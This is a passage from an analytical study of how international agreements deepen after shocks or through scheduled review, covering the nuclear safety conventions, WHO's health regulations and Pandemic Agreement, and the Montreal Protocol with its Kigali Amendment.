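The early record offers little evidence that the conventions changed what states did. No state had formally invoked the Early Notification Convention by 1998, according to the IAEA Bulletin. The Assistance Convention was first used for the 1987 radiological accident at Goiânia, Brazil. Over the next decade the IAEA coordinated help in emergencies from El Salvador to Viet Nam, whether or not the country had signed, so the treaty was not strictly necessary for this work. The emergency centre that the agency built to carry out the conventions may have mattered more. In 1991 it collected and passed on information about an incident at a Russian plant near St Petersburg, although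 nobody had invoked the Early Notification Convention, and by 1996 it could send data to 245 national contact points.

### The Convention on Nuclear Safety

The two conventions of 1986 deal with what happens once an accident has begun. Governments did not agree on a treaty about preventing accidents until 1994. Formal work started only in September 1991, more than five years after Chernobyl, when the IAEA's General Conference asked for an outline of what such a treaty might contain. A working group met seven times between May 1992 and early 1994, a diplomatic conference followed in June 1994, and states began to sign the Convention on Nuclear Safety that September. It entered into force in October 1996.

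The subject matter probably explains much of the delay. A government that promises to notify its neighbours of an accident has to do very little until one happens, whereas a treaty on reactor safety affects how each country designs, licenses, staffs and inspects its plants. Governments regarded these as national responsibilities and had always kept the IAEA's detailed safety standards voluntary. They also had no short text that they could turn into a treaty over a summer.

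The negotiators settled on general duties and regular reporting. The convention applies to civil nuclear power plants on land. Each party must have safety laws and a regulator, assess the safety of its plants and prepare for emergencies. The convention does not refer to the IAEA's detailed standards. The officials wrote in the Bulletin that fixed standards might have led to a "stagnation of nuclear safety". That concern is fair because engineering knowledge changes faster than treaties do, but leaving the standards out also made the convention easier to accept for governments that did not want to be bound by them.

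The parties review each other's work at meetings no more than three years apart, instead of setting binding standards. Each government writes a report on how it carries out its duties. Other governments send written questions, and groups of countries then discuss the answers in Vienna and agree on points for improvement. The first review meeting took place in April 1999, thirteen years after the disaster that led to it.

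Plant operators copied the American model more directly. After Chernobyl they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which applies INPO's methods of peer evaluation and shared performance data internationally. INPO also contributed to the governments' review by helping the NRC prepare *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026).

Peer review can identify a weakness without getting a government to fix it. At the 2008 meeting, other countries criticised Japan for its slow reform of a reporting system that had relied on falsified inspection data, and urged it to check how well its reactors could withstand earthquakes. These exchanges became public only because Bloomberg obtained documents under a freedom of information law and described them in *U.S. Said to Join Russia in Blocking Fukushima Safety Response*. A former French envoy had called the process's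 secrecy "shocking" in 2005.

### Fukushima and the Swiss amendment

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused three meltdowns at Fukushima Daiichi, and about 160,000 people fled the contamination. The IAEA held a ministerial meeting in June, and all of its member states endorsed an Action Plan on Nuclear Safety in September. The plan was not legally binding, and much of the practical response came from national authorities. By early 2015 nearly all parties with nuclear plants had reassessed whether those plants could survive extreme events, or had promised to, and several had ordered improvements.

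In December 2013 Switzerland proposed writing the main lesson into the convention as a new paragraph, which the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015) reproduces. It would have required states to design and build nuclear plants to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid releases that cause long-term contamination outside the plant. A second sentence applied the same objectives to existing plants, to identify and carry out "appropriate safety improvements".

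The amendment's second sentence would be expensive to carry out. French regulators required a "hardened core" at each plant, with bunkers for backup power and extra cooling systems, and Bloomberg put the cost at about 13 billion dollars for 59 reactors, or about 220 million each. American companies planned to spend about 3 billion dollars on portable generators and cooling reserves for roughly 100 reactors, or about 30 million each. American plants were already struggling to compete with cheap natural gas, and American officials worried that the amendment would make their country appear to take safety less seriously than Europe. Russia, the largest exporter of reactors, also opposed it. China and India gave it some support because, diplomats said, the new reactors they were building would be cheaper to adapt than old ones.

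The decision rules gave the amendment's opponents an advantage. At the review meeting in spring 2014, a two-thirds majority voted to hold a diplomatic conference on the amendment. The American delegation resented the vote as an ambush. A working group led by Rafael Grossi, Argentina's ambassador, then prepared the conference and agreed that it should proceed by consensus, which allowed any party to block adoption.

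Grossi concluded that consensus was impossible and offered a political declaration instead. The conference met on 9 February 2015 and adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety the same day. Nasralla (2015), in *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact*, reported opponents' argument that parliaments would take years to ratify an amendment, delaying the improvements it was meant to bring. The concern was reasonable, because the 2005 amendment on nuclear material still lacked enough ratifications to take effect. Grossi also warned that an amendment could create two sets of rules, one for states that accepted it and another for the rest. Hans Wanner, the head of the Swiss regulator, thought the resistance was mainly political. He said some governments would have had great difficulty passing an amendment at home and many feared the cost of upgrading old plants.

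The Declaration is at least as specific as the Swiss text on new plants but weaker on existing ones. Builders of new plants should avoid releases that come too early for people to be protected and releases large enough to require long-term protective measures. Governments should assess existing plants regularly and make improvements that are "reasonably practicable or achievable", which leaves each regulator to decide how much expense is reasonable. According to Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition*, Switzerland had wanted operators to install backup systems that would contain contamination after an accident.

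### What the review meetings have done with the Declaration

The parties did tie the Declaration to the convention's timetable by promising to report on its principles from then on and to examine each other's technical standards at the next review meeting, in 2017. At that meeting, most parties said their national rules already reflected the principles, or would if they started a nuclear programme. A few reported technical problems and a lack of guidance on applying the principles to existing reactors (Jammal, 2017, *Report of the President of the Review Meeting*). Germany proposed adding the Declaration to the guidelines for national reports. The parties disagreed over how much future meetings should discuss the principles and needed three sessions to reach a consensus. They then reaffirmed that governments should keep following the principles and reporting on them.

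The parties postponed the next meeting, due in 2020, because of the COVID-19 pandemic and combined it with the following one, which left six years between meetings. The Convention on Nuclear Safety's *Summary Report* (2023) records that all but one of the parties with operating plants had confirmed in their national reports that they were following the principles. The remaining party explained in its presentation how it met them.

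At the latest meeting, in April 2026, the parties again found that national reports showed "continued alignment" with the Declaration. The Convention on Nuclear Safety's *Summary Report* (2026) covers the subject in one paragraph and sets no new requirement. These findings rest largely on governments' own accounts. They show that the principles have become a normal part of reporting, but not whether the Declaration has made any old reactor safer.

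Participation in the reviews has also become less complete. One of 80 parties failed to submit a report in 2017, compared with 13 of 98 in 2026. None of the 13 operates a nuclear power plant, so the missing reports matter less for safety than they otherwise would. But peer review depends on parties asking questions, and 33 sent none in writing before the 2026 meeting.

War has exposed a more serious limit. Russia seized Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant and claimed jurisdiction over it in its national report for 2026. The EEAS's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), a statement from the European Union's diplomatic service on behalf of most member states, condemned the claim and complained that Ukraine's regulator could no longer enter the plant. The review meeting's summary, which the parties must adopt by consensus, records that one party had lost control of an installation because of armed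 conflict, but names neither country in that passage. The parties plan to meet again in April 2029.

### Why the results differed

Harm across borders helps explain why Chernobyl led to treaties and Three Mile Island did not. It does not explain why a duty to warn neighbours took five months after Chernobyl and a convention on preventing accidents took eight years. The differences between these two measures explain that gap better than the accident does.

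After Chernobyl, the missing rule was easy to state: a government must tell other countries when radioactive material may reach them. The IAEA already had most of the wording. The faults that Fukushima revealed were harder to turn into a rule, because the right protection against floods and earthquakes varies from site to site. Switzerland still reduced its proposal to a single paragraph after consulting experts and officials from more than 50 countries, but a clear text was not enough for it to succeed.

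The results fit better with the burden on those who would have to change their behaviour. States made it compulsory to warn neighbours about a civil reactor accident, which was easy to do, but kept it voluntary to report a weapons accident, which might have revealed military secrets. The Convention on Nuclear Safety became acceptable to states once it left out binding technical standards. The Vienna Declaration uses firmer language for plants not yet built than for those already running.

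Cost is not a complete explanation. Much of the evidence about motives in 2015 comes from unnamed diplomats and from Wanner, whose side lost, and the American objection to a long ratification would also have applied to a cheap amendment. But a comparison with the European Union suggests that cost mattered. In July 2014, while the Swiss proposal was still under negotiation, the European Union adopted a directive that required its members to address the safety of their old reactors. Some European operators, including France's, were already paying for such upgrades, so a binding rule added less to their costs than it would have added to those of their American competitors.

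## Epidemics and health rules: a stalled revision restarted by outbreaks

Governments wrote two treaties within five months of Chernobyl, but they took ten years to revise the International Health Regulations, the binding rules meant to keep diseases from spreading between countries. The World Health Assembly, in which every member of the World Health Organization (WHO) has a vote, ordered the revision in May 1995 because of a general resurgence of infectious diseases and the growth of air travel, rather than a single outbreak. The work then repeatedly missed its target dates. Governments finished it in 2005, two years after severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) had spread from China to several other countries.

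### Rules for three old diseases

In *From International Sanitary Conventions to Global Health Security*, Fidler (2005) traces the old Regulations to 1851, when European governments met to discuss cholera, plague and yellow fever. After WHO removed smallpox from the list in 1981, the Regulations again covered only those three diseases, so a government that discovered an Ebola outbreak had no duty under them to report it.

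Governments often did not report even the listed diseases because they feared losing trade and tourism, according to WHO's *Revision of the International Health Regulations* (2003), a report to the Assembly. WHO could act only on what the affected government told it. It had once announced an outbreak of a listed disease without a report from the government, when cholera reached Guinea in 1970, and its director-general admitted that the Regulations did not support doing so.

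WHO's first draft of new rules, in January 1998, would have required governments to report syndromes, such as acute haemorrhagic fever, without waiting for doctors to identify a disease. In a trial in 22 countries, officials found syndromes hard to report, and WHO could not match each syndrome to fixed measures for controlling its spread. WHO then proposed a broader duty to report any health risk of urgent international concern, including chemical and radioactive ones. This extended the Regulations into areas that trade and environmental law already covered, so the drafters had to check their text against World Trade Organization rules. The target date for finishing slipped from 1998 to 1999, 2000, 2003 and then 2004.

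WHO changed its practice without waiting for the revised Regulations. From 1997 it built up a network of laboratories, agencies and other partners that looked for signs of outbreaks in all available sources, including the internet. Between January 1998 and March 2002 the network investigated 538 outbreaks in 132 countries. Fidler points out that the Regulations gave WHO no authority to collect information in this way, and suspects that the network's success made the revision seem less urgent.

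### What SARS changed

Doctors first recognised SARS in late February 2003, when staff at a Hanoi hospital fell ill with an unexplained pneumonia. Within two weeks WHO learned of similar outbreaks in Hong Kong, Singapore and Toronto. Chinese officials had withheld information about earlier cases, and the International Health Regulations did not require them to report a new disease.

Comparing two versions of one resolution helps separate the effect of SARS from what governments already intended. WHO's executive board approved a draft on 24 January 2003, a month before anyone recognised the disease. The draft endorsed a plan to adopt the new Regulations in 2005 but did not mention unofficial reports of outbreaks. In amendments proposed on 16 May, the director-general, Gro Harlem Brundtland, asked for authority to use such reports, to warn other countries of a serious threat and to send teams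 to investigate. WHO would have to inform the government concerned before issuing a warning or sending a team.

The Assembly accepted most of this on 28 May, but its resolution is more cautious. WHO must base its warnings on criteria developed jointly with member states, and its teams are to work with national authorities. Even so, WHO gained political backing for its new methods two years before the Regulations were ready.

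SARS did not change the planned adoption date, but Fidler calls the outbreak the "tipping point" because work on the revision sped up afterwards. WHO issued its first complete draft in January 2004, and more than 500 delegates from over 150 states came to negotiate that November. An outbreak of avian influenza in Asia added to the pressure. WHO had missed every earlier target, and without SARS it might well have missed the adoption date too.

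The negotiators still needed three sessions. The United States wanted governments to give WHO information and samples if they had evidence of a deliberate release of a biological, chemical or radioactive agent. Brazil and Iran opposed this, and some feared that disputes over weapons would damage WHO's neutrality. China and Taiwan also clashed over whether the Regulations would apply to Taiwan directly. The negotiators agreed on a text on 14 May 2005, and the Assembly adopted it on 23 May. It took effect in June 2007.

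### What the 2005 Regulations added

A government must now notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing any event in its territory that may be a "public health emergency of international concern", whatever the cause. An annex helps officials decide which events qualify. WHO may also use information from other sources and ask the government to verify it. The director-general can declare an international emergency and recommend how countries should respond, for example by screening travellers or keeping borders open. The Regulations gave countries five years to build basic systems for detecting and responding to outbreaks.

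WHO's regulations bind all members that do not opt out, without the need for ratification. But the 2005 text has no penalties, and countries may ignore WHO's recommendations. WHO also cannot send investigators into a country that refuses them.

Much of the revision's content was older than SARS. The 1998 draft already allowed WHO to use unofficial sources, and by 2002 WHO had proposed that it could issue recommendations and that countries would have to build national systems. SARS mainly made governments more willing to finish the revision. WHO's handling of the outbreak also gave governments a successful example of most of the methods they were being asked to approve.

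### Ebola: criticism of WHO, but no new treaty

The next major test was Ebola, which spread through Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone in 2014. WHO declared an international emergency only in August, months after the outbreak had come to light, and critics blamed it for the delay. Seven major reviews, which the encyclopedia article *International Health Regulations* summarises, also blamed governments' poor compliance with the Regulations.

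The Regulations already required governments to report an outbreak of this kind, and WHO's director-general could already declare an emergency. The five-year period for building national systems had ended in 2012, but the affected countries still lacked laboratories, staff and money, and a new legal duty would not have supplied them. Governments therefore focused on WHO itself and created its Health Emergencies Programme in 2016.

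The reviews did identify one possible new rule. Countries assessed their own readiness, and all seven reviews found self-assessment inadequate and called for stronger verification. Governments could have made outside inspection compulsory, but they developed external evaluations that a country can choose to invite, much like the voluntary reviews of nuclear plants that followed Three Mile Island.

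### COVID-19: amended Regulations and a new agreement

COVID-19 was a far larger shock than SARS or Ebola, and governments responded by amending the Regulations and negotiating a separate treaty on pandemics.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| January 2020 | WHO declares COVID-19 an international emergency |
| December 2021 | Governments agree to negotiate a pandemic treaty |
| June 2024 | The Assembly adopts amendments to the Regulations |
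| 20 May 2025 | The Assembly adopts the Pandemic Agreement, without its annex on sharing pathogens |
| September 2025 | The amendments take effect for most states |
| May 2026 | The Assembly gives negotiators another year to finish the annex |
| 13 November 2026 | A ninth round of talks on the annex ends without a final text |

The amendments took two years to negotiate, according to *WHO* (Ramakrishnan, 2024), a report for the Third World Network, which follows the talks from the perspective of developing countries. They create a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and commit governments to work together on finance and access to medical products. WHO's resolution on the amendments also provides for a new committee of member states to oversee the Regulations. It makes a scheduled review part of the response to a shock, as the Assembly is to examine in May 2027 how the Regulations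 are working.

The Pandemic Agreement covers pandemic prevention, preparedness and response. Under its most demanding provision, manufacturers would donate at least 10 percent of their vaccines, treatments and tests in a pandemic and reserve another 10 percent for WHO at cost (Sassmannshausen and Cullinan, 2026, *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises 'Ideological Polarisation'*). In return they would get access to samples and genetic data of dangerous pathogens. But governments left the details of this exchange to an annex, and no state can sign or ratify the agreement until the Assembly has adopted that annex.

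Some states have moved away from both texts. In January 2025, President Trump ordered the United States to leave WHO, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO* reported that the United States stayed out of the final negotiations on the Pandemic Agreement. The United States also rejected the amended Regulations in July 2025. Argentina announced that it would leave WHO too. No state voted against the agreement in committee, but eleven abstained, including Russia, Iran, Italy and Poland. The Assembly adopted it by consensus the next day.

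### The dispute over the annex

The annex would set up a Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing system. Negotiators have worked on it since July 2025 and were supposed to finish by May 2026. They disagree largely about what companies must promise before they see the data.

The African governments want countries or regional centres to keep control of pathogen samples and data. A manufacturer would sign one contract for access to the data and another with WHO on sharing the resulting products. More than 80 developing countries submitted draft contracts in December 2025. They also want companies to pay subscriptions, transfer technology and license their products to other manufacturers. The European Union prefers a system with several routes to access, including open databases. Its negotiator, Americo Zampetti, told members of the European Parliament that the annex was holding the whole agreement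 "hostage".

Scientists can begin designing a vaccine as soon as they have a pathogen's genetic sequence, so waiting for contracts could lead to deaths. But if companies can download the sequence freely, developing countries lose most of their bargaining power. Some negotiators argue that companies will obtain sequences anyway. Pakistan replied in November that finding data somewhere is different from having timely, lawful and traceable access to it (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*).

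The latest round seems to have narrowed the gap. Tovar da Silva Nunes, the Brazilian ambassador who co-chairs the talks, reported considerable progress on access and benefits (News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026). Governments reaffirmed that they aim to submit the annex to the Assembly in May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

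### Why the largest shock led to such a slow result

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) counts an AI-assisted pandemic among the crises that might prompt rules on AI. It compares past crises and finds that a lasting response depends on how people frame the event, who has accepted authority, whether institutions are ready and whether the main parties' incentives align. WHO already existed and had experience of revising health rules, so the lack of a forum cannot explain the delay, but the other conditions were much weaker.

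Governments never agreed on the origin of COVID-19. Some suspected a laboratory accident, others a natural jump from animals, and China did not give WHO's scientific advisers all the data they requested. Investigators could trace Chernobyl's fallout to one reactor, and the missing duty was obvious, but each explanation for COVID-19 implied a different remedy, such as tighter laboratory controls or closer supervision of animal markets. The dispute also made it harder to discuss stronger powers of investigation without seeming to accuse China. Neither the amendments nor the Pandemic Agreement lets WHO investigators enter a country without its consent.

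Unequal access to vaccines probably did more to delay the annex. Developing countries had shared samples quickly during the pandemic, but rich countries bought most of the early vaccine doses, and COVAX, the international programme meant to distribute vaccines fairly, fell short. For many developing countries, the main failure was therefore in how products were distributed, and they want guarantees before they share pathogens again. The pandemic convinced both developing countries and European governments that they needed an agreement, but they want different ones. Europe's pharmaceutical industries would bear much of the cost of the guarantees.

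Rivalry between the United States and China made cooperation harder, and the American withdrawal removed a major funder of WHO and the home of many large drug companies. But the rivalry cannot fully explain the delay, because the annex remained stalled after the United States had left, mainly over differences between European and developing countries.

Public attention also faded. Governments agreed to negotiate while the Omicron variant was spreading, but WHO ended the COVID-19 emergency two years before the Assembly adopted the agreement. In September 2026, one of the agreement's architects warned against further delay (Health Policy Watch, *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum*, 2026). But some delegations told the Third World Network that month that there was no reason to rush decisions with such high stakes (Ramakrishnan, *WHO*, 2026). The South Centre (2026),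 an organisation of developing countries, argued that negotiators could have finished earlier if they had worked from those countries' proposals.

New outbreaks have not ended the deadlock over the annex. At the Assembly in May 2026, WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, cited recent outbreaks of hantavirus and Ebola as reasons to finish it. Governments then extended the talks by a year, as EEAS reported. By September the Democratic Republic of Congo was facing the fastest Ebola outbreak on record. The outbreaks reminded governments of the danger but could do little to settle their dispute over who should pay and who should control the data.

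### The case that the agreement is a large step

WHO calls the Pandemic Agreement the first of its kind and its adoption historic, and there are good reasons to take that view seriously. The old Regulations dealt mainly with reporting outbreaks and limiting damage to trade, while the agreement also addresses who gets vaccines, which governments had competed fiercely for a few years earlier. Governments also reached consensus while the United States was leaving WHO. The global health scholar Matthew Kavanagh told CIDRAP that this might be the best outcome available if other countries could come together.

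The pace also seems less slow when compared with the earlier revision. If the Assembly adopts the annex in May 2027, governments will have spent about five and a half years on a new treaty, whereas they spent ten revising existing rules. In November, Tedros urged negotiators to accept a workable system that they could strengthen later, rather than try to "design a perfect system for all time".

This is a reasonable defence of starting with an imperfect treaty, but the provisions that would change conduct most still depend on the unfinished annex. Even after the Assembly adopts the annex, the agreement needs 60 ratifications to take effect and will bind only the states that ratify it. The amended Regulations already apply to most of the world, but they require much less of vaccine manufacturers and the governments that host them.

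## Scheduled review with power to tighten: the Montreal Protocol

No other case offers stronger evidence that an agreement can deepen through routine review than the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer, which governments signed in September 1987. Its parties review their limits on a timetable and can tighten them by vote, and the new limits bind all parties without ratification. In 1990 and 1992 they used this power to turn a promise to halve the use of certain chemicals into a promise to stop using them by 1996. By contrast, negotiators on the Pandemic Agreement must satisfy almost every government before its main duties can take effect.

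The main chemicals were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans, foam and electronics because they are stable, non-toxic and cheap. Benedick (2005) recounts in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* that two chemists concluded in 1974 that CFCs drift into the stratosphere, where radiation breaks them apart and releases chlorine. Chlorine destroys ozone, which absorbs ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer and damages crops. Benedick was the chief American negotiator of the Protocol, so his account, which he gave as testimony to the United States Senate, is well informed but not impartial.

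### How the parties can tighten the limits

The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) reproduces the original treaty. Industrial countries had to freeze consumption of five CFCs at the 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut it to 20 percent below that level from July 1993 and 50 percent below from July 1998. The treaty required only a freeze for halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers. Consumption means production plus imports minus exports, with each chemical weighted by how much it can damage ozone. Developing countries that used little of these chemicals could delay every step by ten years.

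Article 6 requires the parties to assess the limits in 1990 and at least every four years after that, based on current knowledge of the science, environmental effects, technology and economics. At least a year before each assessment, the parties must convene panels of experts, which must report within a year.

Article 2(9) lets the parties act on the results by changing the size and timing of the cuts for any chemical the treaty already controls, provided the secretariat has circulated the proposal six months ahead. They must first try to reach consensus. If that fails, a two-thirds majority of those voting is enough, and under the 1987 text that majority had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption. The decision, called an adjustment, binds all parties, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after they receive official notice. Adding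 a new chemical requires an amendment and ratification.

North America, Europe and Japan accounted for about 80 percent of consumption, so the original rule let the largest users block any adjustment. The parties changed the rule in 1990. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II* (1990), the two-thirds majority must now include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the other parties. Either group can still stop an adjustment, but no single government can. This affects bargaining even without a vote, because a reluctant government knows that the others could go ahead without it. Switzerland lacked this leverage when it tried to strengthen the Convention on Nuclear Safety in 2015.

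The drafters also made one of the cuts hard to cancel. The 50 percent reduction would go ahead unless two-thirds of the parties voting, representing at least two-thirds of consumption, decided otherwise. A government that wanted to keep the weaker limit therefore needed a large majority, whereas under most agreements it could keep the limit by doing nothing.

Shipping treaties avoid the delay of ratification by another method, known as tacit acceptance. Under the 1974 International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, most technical changes enter into force on a set date unless more than a third of the parties, or parties that own at least half of the world's merchant tonnage, object in time. A change therefore does not have to wait for busy parliaments to act. A state that objects can stay outside the change, much as a state can opt out of the International Health Regulations. The Montreal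 Protocol uses a similar rule for a secondary matter, its lists of products containing CFCs that parties may not import from non-members. Only parties that have not objected to a list have to apply it, whereas an adjustment binds dissenters too.

### From a 50 percent cut to zero

The parties adjusted the CFC limits in London in June 1990 and in Copenhagen in November 1992. The table shows how much an industrial country could consume under each schedule, as a percentage of its 1986 level. The London and Copenhagen figures come from the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex I* (1990) and *Annex I* (1992).

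| Year | Montreal, 1987 | London, 1990 | Copenhagen, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 100, then 80 from July | 100 | 100 |
| 1994 | 80 | 100 | 25 |
| 1995 | 80 | 50 | 25 |
| 1996 | 80 | 50 | 0 |
| 1997 | 80 | 15 | 0 |
| 1998 | 80, then 50 from July | 15 | 0 |
| 1999 | 50 | 15 | 0 |
| 2000 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a country consumed 100,000 tonnes of these CFCs in 1986. Leaving aside exemptions for essential uses, it could have consumed 575,000 tonnes in total from 1993 to 2000 under the Montreal schedule, 345,000 under London's and 150,000 under Copenhagen's. The 1987 Montreal schedule also allowed it 50,000 tonnes every year after that. London set the first end date, and Copenhagen brought it forward by four years. The London schedule was looser than Montreal's in 1993 and 1994, because the parties dropped the early 20 percent cut when they agreed on a complete phase-out.

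The new limits became law within a year of adoption. The London adjustments took effect in March 1991, a little over eight months after they were adopted, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The Copenhagen adjustments took effect on 22 September 1993, ten months after that meeting, according to the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook*.

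The parties had the first expert assessment when they met in London. Governments had set up four panels in October 1988, before the treaty was in force, and several hundred experts contributed. The *Draft Synthesis Report* (1989), which the United Nations Environment Programme prepared for the parties, compared five options by how much chlorine each would leave in the atmosphere. The chlorine level at the time was about 3 parts per billion, and the severe ozone losses over Antarctica had begun at 1.5 to 2.

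If every country kept to the 1987 limits, atmospheric chlorine would still rise to about 8 parts per billion by 2050. Eliminating CFCs completely would still leave it at about 6, because other chemicals would continue to add chlorine. Also ending the use of carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform, two industrial chemicals that the treaty did not cover, would bring it to about 3.5. Chlorine would fall slightly below its 1989 level only if governments also restricted the substitutes for CFCs.

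As these figures show, the parties could phase out CFCs with an adjustment but needed an amendment to control the other two chemicals. They adopted both in London, and only the amendment needed national approval, as CORDIS's *Montreal Protocol amendment increases CFC/halon controls* notes. The most urgent cuts therefore did not have to wait for ratification of the rest.

The technology panel found that countries could cut CFC use by 95 to 98 percent by 2000, and the economics panel found that the first 50 percent would cost little or nothing. This fits Downs and colleagues' view that the early Protocol was shallow. In 1987 governments had promised roughly what industry could do cheaply, and later revisions made the treaty demanding. Falkner (2005) likewise describes the 1987 agreement as a partial solution that later developments transformed.

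### Did the treaty deepen without a shock?

Many accounts treat the 1985 discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole as the shock that produced the Protocol. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* describes governments as "spurred on" by it, and a 1989 journal article, *The evolution of policy responses to stratospheric ozone depletion*, lists it among the reasons for agreement.

The order of events makes this less convincing. In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which provided for research and information exchange but set no limits. At the last moment, the United States and its allies introduced a separate resolution that authorised UNEP to reopen negotiations, with 1987 as the target for a binding protocol. European industry opposed the resolution and many governments were unenthusiastic, according to *Ozone Diplomacy* (2019),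 an essay that draws on Benedick's book of the same name. British scientists published their discovery of the ozone hole two months later, according to EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks*, so governments had chosen the task and the target date before they knew about the hole.

The scientific argument continued after the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole. The British team had found that springtime ozone over its Antarctic station was about 40 percent lower than in the 1960s. American and Japanese satellites had not revealed the decline because their computers discarded readings so far below the models' predictions. Since the models could not explain the hole, most scientists considered it an anomaly that might have natural causes. Thirty years of measurements had shown no significant loss over the middle latitudes, where most people in the industrial countries live. The National Academies' *Ozone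 Depletion* confirms that nobody formally cited the hole as a reason for the Protocol, because scientists had not agreed on its cause.

The discovery of the ozone hole may still have influenced the negotiators, since a government can leave a finding out of its formal case and yet become less willing to wait. Meadows, an environmental scientist who wrote a commentary during the negotiations, described a burst of research, activism and international meetings after the discovery, and noted that the United States had begun to suggest a 95 percent cut in CFC production. Public pressure was probably weaker than later retellings imply. Dialogue Earth cites an American poll from the winter after the signing in which ozone depletion ranked only fourteenth. The hole probably made the 1987 limits stricter, but it did not start the process that led to them.

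A better candidate for a shock came in March 1988. Scientists had flown instruments through the Antarctic stratosphere during the final negotiations in Montreal, and they announced their first results about two weeks after the signing. In March the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group, presented a review of all the measurements at a press conference. It had found ozone losses of 1.7 to 3 percent over the Northern Hemisphere, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*, and concluded that CFCs and halons were responsible for the Antarctic hole. The models behind the new treaty had predicted neither result.

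The reaction was fast. The chairman of the chemical company DuPont had just refused three senators' request to stop making CFCs, but three weeks later the company announced that it would stop as substitutes became available. In September the head of the United States Environmental Protection Agency called for a complete phase-out, which the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) described as a major change of policy. Both came well before the first scheduled assessment. The London adjustments therefore followed a shock, although it came from a scientific report and had not visibly injured anyone.

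Copenhagen is a better example of scheduled review deepening an agreement. Two years in advance, the London text committed the parties to reviewing the CFC schedule in 1992 "with the objective of accelerating" it. In 1991 the panels reported in their second assessment that a faster phase-out was possible. Alarming news also played some part, because an expedition found significant ozone loss over the Northern Hemisphere at around the same time. But the parties would have met to consider a proposal for faster cuts whatever the expedition had found.

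Without the findings of March 1988, the 1990 review would still have taken place, and the technology panel would still have reported that CFC users could go well beyond a 50 percent cut. Governments would probably have tightened the controls somewhat on that basis. Agreement on a complete phase-out is much less certain, because the governments and companies that had resisted controls could have kept arguing that the danger was only theoretical. The findings therefore mainly explain why governments wanted to go so far in 1990. The result bound all of them within a year because of the adjustment rule, without which the findings would have led to another round of treaty-making and ratification.

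### Substitutes, money and trade

Governments tightened the limits partly because alternatives were becoming available, and the treaty helped create them. Once manufacturers knew that the market for CFCs would shrink, research into replacements became a better investment. Four months after the signing, several hundred industry representatives attended a trade fair for CFC substitutes in Washington. The telephone company AT&T and a small firm in Florida developed a circuit-board cleaner made from citrus fruit. The 1989 assessment forecast that new chemicals would take over only about 40 percent of the CFC market, and that changes in products and processes would replace the rest.

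DuPont and its competitors could also profit from selling the replacements. American producers and users had accepted the idea of international controls in September 1986, three months before formal negotiations began. Some companies would therefore have moved away from CFCs without the reviews, which weakens the case for review as an independent cause. But scheduled assessments gave the technology panel a regular occasion to tell governments what had become feasible, and governments could then require slower companies to catch up with faster ones.

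Developing countries needed a different inducement. An Indian diplomat had told Benedick early in the talks that ozone depletion was a "rich man's problem" and needed a "rich man's solution". The London amendment created the Multilateral Fund, which pays the agreed extra costs that developing countries incur in complying with the limits. The amendment also acknowledged that their ability to comply would depend on this money and on access to technology. If a country could not meet its obligations because the help had not arrived, it could notify the secretariat, and the other parties could not begin proceedings against it while they considered the matter.

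The parties still negotiate the Fund's budget every three years. They have to hear their experts at these meetings but do not have to follow their advice. In November 2026, meeting in Kigali, they agreed on 695 million dollars for 2027 to 2029, including 335 million unspent from earlier years, according to the Ozone Secretariat. Their technology panel had estimated the need at 1.23 to 1.69 billion, as allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported during the talks.

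Trade rules penalized countries that stayed outside the Protocol. Parties had to ban imports of CFCs from non-members within a year of the Protocol's entry into force, and the London amendment required them to end exports to non-members from 1993. A country that refused to join would lose both customers and suppliers for CFCs. The London amendment also closed a gap that weakens many treaties. If a state belongs to the Protocol but has not accepted the controls on a particular chemical, the others must treat it as a non-member when trading that chemical. This fits the view of Downs and colleagues that stricter limits need stronger enforcement.

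### The Kigali Amendment

As manufacturers phased out CFCs, they replaced them partly with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm the ozone layer but can trap thousands of times as much heat as the same amount of carbon dioxide. By 2016 HFC consumption was growing by 10 to 15 percent a year. The treaty did not cover HFCs, so the parties could not use an adjustment to restrict them.

The parties negotiated for seven years and adopted an amendment in Kigali, Rwanda, on 15 October 2016. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) sets out its terms. Industrial countries must cut HFC production and consumption by 85 percent from their baselines by 2036. Most developing countries have until 2045 to reach 80 percent, and a smaller group has until 2047 to reach 85 percent. The amendment took effect in January 2019, after more than the required 20 parties had ratified it.

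No disaster or discovered violation prompted the Kigali Amendment. The parties met every year, had experts who could track the growth of HFCs, and already ran a system for phasing out similar chemicals. The amendment is probably the clearest case in the Protocol's history of deepening without a shock, though annual meetings and persistent negotiation contributed more to it than the four-yearly assessment did.

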